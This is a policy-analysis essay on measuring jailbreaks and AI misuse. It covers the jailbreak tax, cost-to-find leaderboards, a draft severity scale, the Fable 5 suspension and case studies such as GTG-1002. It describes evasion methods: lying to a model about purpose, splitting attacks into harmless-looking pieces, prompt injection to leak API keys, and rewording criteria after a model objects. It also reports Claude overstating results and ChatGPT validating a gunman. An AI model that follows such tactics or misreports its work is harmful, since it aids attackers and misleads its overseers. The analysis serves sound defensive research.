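A jailbroken model may answer the forbidden question and answer it badly. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of ability a jailbreak tax, and they found a way to measure it without asking anyone to grade bomb designs. They took subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, and made models treat them as forbidden, either by instructing a model to refuse them or by training it to. They then ran eight published jailbreaks and marked the answers. The tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

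tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

They measured jailbroken accuracy only on the questions where the jailbreak got past the refusal, so that a jailbreak that rarely works wouldn't automatically look like one that greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of the school problems, but only about 8% under the most damaging jailbreak, a relative drop of 91%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted all those wrong answers as successful attacks.

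An artificial ban on arithmetic might behave differently from real safety training, so the team also rewrote sums to mention bombs or drugs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of these. To check whether odd wording alone confused the model, the team also rewrote the same sums to mention unicorns and magic potions. Two of the jailbreaks got Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

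The loss of accuracy varied greatly from one jailbreak to another, with no clear link to how often each one worked. Attacks that heavily rewrote the request tended to reduce accuracy the most, while a few others left it almost intact. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and the loss wasn't reliably greater on harder problems.

The tax is not a reliable defence. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Its testers are experts who can try several techniques and keep one that reduces accuracy only slightly. A novice would find this harder, because comparing techniques requires knowing which answers are right, and someone who knows that has less need of the model. The tax therefore probably protects best against the least skilled attackers, but this is a guess, because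 Nikolić and colleagues tested models, not people.

The most direct way to test whether a model's answers help people is to give them a task and compare how they do with and without the model. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not probabilities, so if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that just over half of the model group did. Writing a feasible protocol is still some way from getting a result in a laboratory. To isolate what a jailbreak adds, a study would also need a group using the same model with its safeguards working.

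### What it costs to find one

FAR.AI accounts for repeated attempts by adding up their cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, far too many to run, so FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random and tested them in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it passed FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold in at least one domain. The headline price is the average amount an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a universal attack.

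In July 2026 that price was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For an attacker interested only in hacking, the price for Grok was $24. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates what the $58 buys by saying it was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every domain. By the technical report's definition, it buys an attack that is universal in at least one domain. The most important exception is biology, where experts who chose the combinations themselves found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. Readers worried mainly about biological weapons should check the separate biology results before drawing conclusions from the overall price.

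The $14,000 figure needs more careful interpretation than the $58 figure because it comes from a search that found nothing. By a standard rule of thumb, if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably no higher than about three in 1,000, but it could be anywhere below that. A larger search that also failed would have justified a higher price, so the real gap between the best and worst defended models could be much more than a hundredfold.

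It could also be smaller, since Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Those attacks are more powerful but usually more complicated and expensive. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article that shares a co-author with the FAR.AI study, reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That doesn't contradict a clean result on the leaderboard, because FAR.AI claims only that those two models withstood the attacks it ran.

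Expertise also changes the price of jailbreaking the weaker models. Of the 500 attacks that experts built, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% for the random search. The experts mostly did better in the domains where the random search had done well, so random search seems to be a fair guide to where a model is weak, though it understates how weak. FAR.AI also warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

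Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Google has an obvious interest in saying so after a poor result, but the objection is fair because FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a jailbreak and did not try to measure the damage someone could do with the answers.

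AISI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by the expert time needed. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its testers jailbroke the earlier model in about 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, but the later one took them more than seven hours and they had to develop a new technique. This is progress, but only in one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. He calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking. AISI's team has been learning for two years, so a jailbreak that took it seven hours in 2025 may have been harder than one that took seven hours a year earlier.

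AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, while FAR.AI found none in two of the four it tested. This is probably mostly because AISI's testers keep searching for new attacks, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set.

Dollars and hours both measure how hard it is to discover a technique, but reusing it can take almost no money or time. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, the next person may need only a few minutes, at least until the developer blocks it.

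### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating individual jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only hacking. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor considers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
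| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

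The first and third axes concern different skills. A jailbreak might require no prompting skill but produce output that only a professional hacker could use. Poor output also lowers the capability gain. If a technique produces ten supposed vulnerabilities and nine are false, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify the real one.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that the developer has no quick fix or that the jailbreak does more damage when combined with another.

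Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in logging software that a huge number of programs relied on. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is CJS-0.

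This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it means a jailbreak's score can fall because hacking tools have become easier to get elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos. Anthropic is a competitor, though it also cites a US government assessment that reached a similar view. If the results are right, a jailbreak that gets a Claude model to build such exploits now adds much less than it would have before GLM-5.3 came out, so its score should fall. A government that used average CJS levels to track safety could therefore see improvement while the danger was growing.

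Adding the scores causes another problem. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public, effortless technique that works on everything but barely improves on existing tools would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but takes skill to use and is still secret, would score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. The first ranks higher even though the second would do much more harm if misused. A small change in judgment can also change the rating sharply. If the assessor had judged the first technique's small gain to be no gain, it would have dropped straight to CJS-0.

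A later, similar framework partly deals with this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published version 1.0 and opened it for comment until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four similar scores from 0 to 3, but the score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A jailbreak that adds little capability should therefore no longer get a high rating just because it is public and easy to use. The top score for gain goes to a jailbroken model that performs about as well as one with no safeguards, or in Nikolić and colleagues' terms, a jailbreak with almost no tax. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until the consultation ends.

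### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic developed CJS in response to an incident that is a good test of all these measures. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals inside and outside the country from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

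Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped pioneer bug bounty programmes, says the researchers used an ordinary request to repair code. That would take no money and very little skill, so an assessor would presumably score the jailbreak high for ease of weaponization. But the evidence on capability gain suggests a low score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If attackers could already get all of this elsewhere, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0.

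That conclusion suits Anthropic, which wrote the zero-gain rule within weeks of an incident that would be rated informational under it. The ban on lowering a level doesn't help much, because the assessor decides the capability gain before assigning a level. A company that assesses a model it sells has a strong reason to find zero gain.

The evidence for zero is also incomplete, because the tests may have been too easy. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes Moussouris's description of the Amazon tests, in which researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted themselves. If any competent model could find those flaws, a tie between Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 would mostly show that the test was easy. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says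 the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

Few outsiders can judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Moussouris is the best informed, and told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. According to *Feds freaked over Fable 5*, Anthropic gave it to her privately. That doesn't make her wrong, but it means the company under scrutiny chose its independent reader. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and calls the US response outsized, but acknowledges that it knows very little about the details.

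Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A published assessment from CAISI would be better evidence than the company's summary. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* overstates that summary by saying that CAISI verified the success rate of Anthropic's new safety classifier.

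The new classifier shows how a success rate can mislead in the developer's favour. Anthropic trained it on the behaviour in the Amazon report, and says that it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover variations that an attacker might try next. More importantly, when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore probably made very little difference to what an attacker could get for the flaws in the report. It would matter for harder flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't.

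Anthropic says that the repaired classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the repair was worth it. Defenders may lose the most, because they use the same requests to find and fix flaws before an attacker does.

None of this shows that the government was wrong to act on 12 June. It had a report of a bypass three days after the product launched, and Anthropic spent the next two weeks working through the evidence with officials and Amazon. The comparison with other models eventually made the jailbreak look minor, and testers can run that comparison quickly if they have the materials ready. A government that kept a set of test flaws, sorted by which public models can find them, could probably get a first answer within a day or two.

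### How many people will try

A jailbreak's severity score says little about how many people want to use it. The expected harm is roughly

people who try × share who get a usable answer × added chance that the answer leads to harm × size of the harm

CJS covers parts of the last three terms. Discoverability affects how many people could try a technique, but one can be on a public forum for months without attracting anyone who intends an attack. Ranking jailbreaks by severity alone can put the one with the lower expected loss first. Suppose a severe jailbreak reaches 10 people who would use it, each with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million. A minor jailbreak that helps 20,000 fraudsters, each with a 10% chance of stealing an extra $5,000, has an expected loss of $10 million.

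Software security has already faced this problem. For nearly two decades, companies have rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, points to research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Security teams now often add a second system, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. According to the newsletter, this lets them cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

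Nobody has an equivalent forecast for jailbreaks, and one would be harder to build. The software forecast draws on sensors across the internet that record attacks as they happen, but attempts to jailbreak a commercial chatbot appear mainly in its developer's logs. Developers could publish how many accounts tried a known technique each month, and how many of those went on to ask for something dangerous, without revealing the technique.

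A score for the technique alone also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with an AI agent that can act on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak might get a rude reply from the chatbot but destroy a database through the agent. An outside assessor can't know everywhere customers have deployed a model, so each customer would have to adjust the score for its own systems. The newsletter predicts that most won't, because most companies never adjusted their CVSS scores this way.

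Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have difficulty gaining credibility, and prefers that it be run by a body such as OWASP, a security nonprofit. Resilient Cyber discloses that its author has an interest, as a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project. An independent owner would help most in scoring capability gain, where a single judgement can reduce a jailbreak to CJS-0. It would still need the developers' logs to estimate how many people will try the jailbreak.

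## How much real misuse depends on jailbreaks

Outsiders can't read developers' logs, but they can study harm that has already happened, mainly through public incident databases, court filings, and developers' reports of misuse they caught. For each case, an investigator wants to know whether the user got past a safeguard, whether a plain request would have worked as well, and what the model added to what the person could already do. Most records include some information about what the model added, but very few show whether a plain request would have worked.

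### What the AI Incident Database can tell us

The largest public collection is the AI Incident Database. Analysts at Hoffmann's institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already traced the chain of events from the deployment of an AI system to the harm in more than 200 entries, and they required a direct link between the two. Hoffmann derived her six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in those chains. Because the analysts had not picked the entries at random and the database had since grown by more than half, she then sorted a random sample of 200 entries to check that the six categories still worked.

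| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example | Could it involve a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | "Nudify" apps that make sexual images of real people | No, because the harm is the app's purpose |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harm | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings | Sometimes |
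| Attacks on AI systems | Someone interferes with the system itself | Researchers found they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic | Yes, and Hoffmann puts jailbreaking here |
| AI failures | The system makes mistakes or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care hours for more than 19% of the people in a programme | No |
| Failures of human oversight | The person who should catch a mistake misses it | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for UK visas, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid | No |
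| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where a company uses it | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable shifts | No |

AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. The difference matters here because a person who builds a harmful tool has no safeguards to get past. These counts overlap, since one incident can involve several mechanisms. Most incidents came from mechanisms that involve no intent to harm, and so no jailbreak.

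Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments that hurt nobody, like the Tesla test. Jailbreaking is the main exception. Hoffmann reports that real attackers often aim to get past a model's safeguards, and that criminals have used dozens of prompting strategies to get help with malware and scams. But her categories don't separate the incidents that needed a jailbreak from the rest, so we can't use her figures to calculate what share of misuse depends on jailbreaks.

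The database's bias towards newsworthy events and against slow harms probably inflates the share of misuse, but one of Hoffmann's rules has the opposite effect. She assumed that a company hadn't meant to cause harm unless there was evidence that it had. That is a fair rule for a researcher without access to company records, but her finding that most harm was unintentional partly reflects this assumption.

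The database is therefore much better for learning how harms happen than how often they happen. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the editors let researchers add their own classifications, so someone could label every entry by whether the user needed a jailbreak. MIT already uses a language model to classify the entries, and reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. But neither researchers nor a model can reliably label an entry if the journalist never learned whether a jailbreak was used. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with a scam that cost the victim $25.6 million, but the size of the loss doesn't show whether the scammers had to defeat a safeguard.

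### GTG-1002

Developers hold the missing evidence because they can read the prompts. The best-documented operation is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a group it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful.

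The group did bypass safeguards, by lying to Claude about who its operators were and what the work was for, and by splitting the attack into pieces that each looked legitimate.

It's less clear whether the attackers needed to lie. Anthropic writes that they had to convince Claude to take part, which suggests it would otherwise have refused, but the company doesn't report trying the same requests without the cover story. The answer probably depends on how much of the attack the attackers requested at once. Claude would very likely have refused a plain request to spy on a foreign ministry, but it might well have agreed to scan a server or check a password without any explanation, since security staff ask for such things every day.

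Claude mainly added labour. Anthropic estimates that it did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A state-backed group could presumably have done the same work with more staff, but we can't tell from Anthropic's figures how many of the break-ins would have happened without Claude.

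### The operations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The accounts of the main hacking cases are rich in detail about what the attackers did with Claude:

- Russian-speaking spies had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware, and rebuild it until they no longer did. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine.
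- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers of one software company in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a continuous search for flaws in network equipment, which yielded more than a dozen possible new ones in a single month.
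- A lone French-speaking hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics, and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name.

Anthropic doesn't explain in any of these accounts how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards, or whether they had to. Claude may simply have done what they asked, in which case its refusal training failed without a jailbreak. Or they may have used cover stories that Anthropic left out, perhaps to avoid teaching others. The answer may well vary by task. Reverse-engineering software and sorting large files are ordinary engineering jobs, but it's hard to think of an innocent way to ask for malware that escapes detection.

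Anthropic says that the attacks were of familiar kinds, but that with Claude one person could now run a campaign that once took a team. Some of the activity was less familiar than this suggests. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and developed the exploit for it with Claude's help.

Several attackers got past access controls by means other than jailbreaks, including key theft and prompt injection. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, so banning the attacker's own account does not stop it. Another criminal used prompt injection, hiding instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal the company's keys, and then tried similar attacks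 on about 30 other AI companies in four days.

The influence operations needed even less trickery. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Rewriting an article with a political slant is an ordinary editing task that newspapers and campaign offices also request. Claude helped the agency produce more articles, but most of those that Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers.

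In a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources. Claude also objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring the station's staff, but the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them.

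OpenAI has reported similar cases. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) cites ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in February 2025 and linked to China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. Debugging code is a routine request, so this probably required no jailbreak. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers had tried to jailbreak Gemini, mostly with basic methods or ones copied from public sources, and had failed.

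### Skill, and who gets caught

In 2024 Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that most misuse of generative AI took little technical skill. That still seems true, but unskilled people can now do much more damage. As early as August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware.

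Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers are now distinguished from low-risk ones by how well they get AI agents and tools to work together (orchestration), rather than by technical skill.

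None of this evidence is a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it describes its 2026 case studies as notable rather than typical. People who give up after a plain request is refused will rarely become case studies. Someone whose plain request works may look like any other customer. People who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no logs with the developer.

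### What happens when people simply ask

Researchers can make harmful requests themselves instead of relying on data about users who get caught. Hussain and Vincent wrote 110 requests for help with surveillance, such as bugging a flat or identifying an anonymous activist, and sent them to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were in plain words and half used jailbreak techniques from earlier research. A person read every reply.

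ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (73%). These rates aren't properly comparable because the two halves contained different requests, and with only 55 on each side, the gap of seven could easily be chance. Putting the rates into the replay formula would therefore give an unreliable estimate, that only about 17% of the successful jailbreaks needed the jailbreak.

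A smaller part of the study provides a better comparison. When ChatGPT didn't help with a plain request, the researchers sent the request again with a standard jailbreak phrase in front. This worked for 8 of the 22 retried requests. So 33 of the 41 requests that eventually got help needed no jailbreak. The true number may be higher, because some of the other eight might have succeeded on a second plain attempt.

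These figures describe only the 110 requests, not surveillance in general. The researchers adjusted the requests' wording after trial runs on ChatGPT, and they included some tasks a legitimate customer might want done, such as planning a network of security cameras. Frequent help with camera placement is much less worrying than equally frequent help with bugging someone's home. However, ChatGPT did give technical specifications for a hidden audio network in a flat in response to a plain request.

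In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that counted Grok's images, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged more than half of the replies harmful. When ChatGPT refused, giving an innocent reason for asking was often enough to change its answer. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, but a 13-year-old could do it.

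### The Florida State University complaint

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. Madison Askins, one of the injured, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in July 2026. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the accused, a student at the university, told ChatGPT about his loneliness, bullying and depression and discussed past school shootings with it. It also alleges that he uploaded photographs of his weapons and asked how they worked, how much press coverage a shooting would get, and when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT answered all of these questions. The complaint does not describe him disguising his questions, using role-play or giving a false reason for asking.

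If Askins is right, plain requests were enough to get ChatGPT's help. It is much harder to establish how much that help added. Her claim that the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT is probably her weakest, because gun makers publish manuals and a student can see when his student union is crowded. Her allegation that ChatGPT flattered and validated a disturbed young man for months may matter more, but it is also harder to test.

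A hunter, a journalist or a new student might innocently ask a version of nearly every question Askins lists, so a classifier that read one message at a time would find little to block. The case resembles GTG-1002, whose operators split their attack into harmless-looking pieces so that Claude wouldn't recognise it. But they hid the connection deliberately, whereas Askins alleges that OpenAI had all the pieces in one user's account and that its systems failed to connect them. She wants OpenAI to assess risk across a user's conversations, which would address this case even if ChatGPT refused every known jailbreak.

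### Two coders, ten incidents

Suppose two people read the public accounts of ten of these incidents and record whether each one needed a jailbreak. Coder A answers yes only if somebody got forbidden help by overcoming a safeguard, and answers no if the account doesn't cover this. Coder B answers yes if anybody used wording to get past an AI system's safeguards or objections at any point. If an account of obviously criminal work doesn't cover this, B answers "can't tell".

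| Incident | What the public account says about safeguards | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Operators deceived Claude about their purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Central African radio station | Claude refused one request and objected to another, and the operator reworded both | No | Yes |
| Attacks on AI companies | The attacker hid instructions in a company's testing system | No | Yes |
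| Russian-speaking spies | Nothing | No | Can't tell |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Nothing | No | Can't tell |
| Chinese-speaking group | Nothing | No | Can't tell |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen keys, but nothing about wording | No | Can't tell |
| Tool for monitoring protests | Users asked for ordinary debugging | No | No |
| Florida State University | Plain questions, according to the complaint | No | No |
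| Grok's images of real people | Mostly plain requests | No | No |

Estimates of how many of the same ten incidents needed a jailbreak range from 10% to 70%, depending on who codes them and how unclear cases are counted. Coder A finds that one did (10%). Coder B finds that three did (30%) and that four are unclear. B's figure rises to 50% if the unclear incidents are excluded, and to 70% if they are all counted as jailbreaks.

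The coders agree on only four incidents out of ten, and some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance is the product of the coders' rates for each answer, added up across the answers. A says yes 10% of the time and no 90%, and B says each 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.30. Kappa is then (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When two language models judged whether ChatGPT had helped in Hussain and Vincent's study, each agreed with the human reader on 85 to 95% of the replies, depending on the instructions. Those models could read the whole reply, whereas A and B have to judge what would have happened if somebody had asked differently, usually from accounts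 that don't include that information.

Talking would resolve some of their disagreement. They could agree that prompt injection isn't a jailbreak. B would then change the answer for the attacks on AI companies to "can't tell", because the account includes nothing else about how the attacker got help from Claude. They could also agree that the radio station didn't need a jailbreak, because Claude refused once and didn't give in, and the operator settled for something milder. B would then have one yes, four noes and five unclear cases, so the share of cases that needed a jailbreak would be between 10% and 60%.

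Outside readers can't narrow the estimate further from public documents. Anthropic could narrow it by stating, for each case, whether Claude had refused a plain version of the request. One line per case would be enough and wouldn't teach attackers anything useful.

Even if people agreed on the share of incidents that depended on jailbreaks, it would apply only to these ten, which are included because they are well documented. It also would not reflect severity, since a propaganda radio station and a mass shooting each count as one incident.

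### Why few jailbreaks so far doesn't mean little danger

Jailbreaks may account for a low share of misuse partly because safeguards work and push attackers toward other methods. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in its 2026 investigations. The safeguards may have kept attackers out, few attackers may have had access, or Anthropic may have missed them. Because the available counts come from systems with safeguards in place, they don't show how much misuse there would be without them.

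Nor can the record so far put a useful limit on a rare catastrophe. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

Roughly four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT with no known attack on the scale that developers fear most. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months. It limits the present risk even less tightly, because the models of 2023 could do far less than today's.

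In the earlier made-up example, the chance of an attack that kills a million people was one in 100,000 each year. At that rate, the chance of four years without such an attack is 99.996%, compared with 100% if there were no risk.

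## How to measure harm from ordinary use

A jailbreak leaves a record of an answer the product's maker meant it to refuse. Harm from ordinary use seldom leaves such clear evidence. Somebody might talk to a chatbot every evening for three months and gradually stop calling their friends, without any single reply in the logs looking wrong. They might also have turned to the chatbot because they were already drifting away from their friends. Lonely and unwell people may well use these products more than others, so a company could find many unhappy people among its heaviest users even if its product made most of them slightly happier.

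Users' own accounts are the weakest evidence, though they help researchers decide what to measure. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) draws on posts about flattery from ChatGPT. Some people worried that constant validation encouraged users to cut off friends and relatives. Others lost faith in their own work when they realised the praise meant nothing. But according to one post, validation by AI improved a woman's mental health. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, and anyone can be wrong about what made them better or worse.

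### Signs of distress in live products

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week, published in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied them to roughly 800 million weekly users to get the numbers of people.

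| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when measuring something so rare. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. For every million users, it would flag 630 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the company would report a rate of 0.16% when the true rate is 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges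 that it has to tolerate some false alarms, but it doesn't give its detector's error rates.

Even a perfect detector would measure distress, not harm. To know how much distress ChatGPT causes, we would have to subtract the rate at which the same people would have been suicidal without it from the observed rate. OpenAI's figures are equally consistent with a baseline of 0.10%, which would mean ChatGPT adds 400,000 people a week to the total, and a baseline of 0.20%, which would mean it reduces the total by the same number.

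Emotional reliance is a partial exception, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI also includes some harm in its definition, which is attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. But in a chat log, someone whose relationships had already collapsed could look much the same as someone who neglected them for ChatGPT.

The post provides better evidence about ChatGPT's replies than about its users. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80% in these conversations. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. These results are good news if OpenAI's standards are right, but they don't show that fewer people were harmed. The rates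 in the table can't show that either, because they measure how many people arrive in distress, which might not change even if every reply were fixed.

### Reading 1.5 million conversations

Researchers can measure harm a little more directly by looking at what the chatbot said and what the user did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for three ways a conversation could leave users worse off by their own standards: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values.

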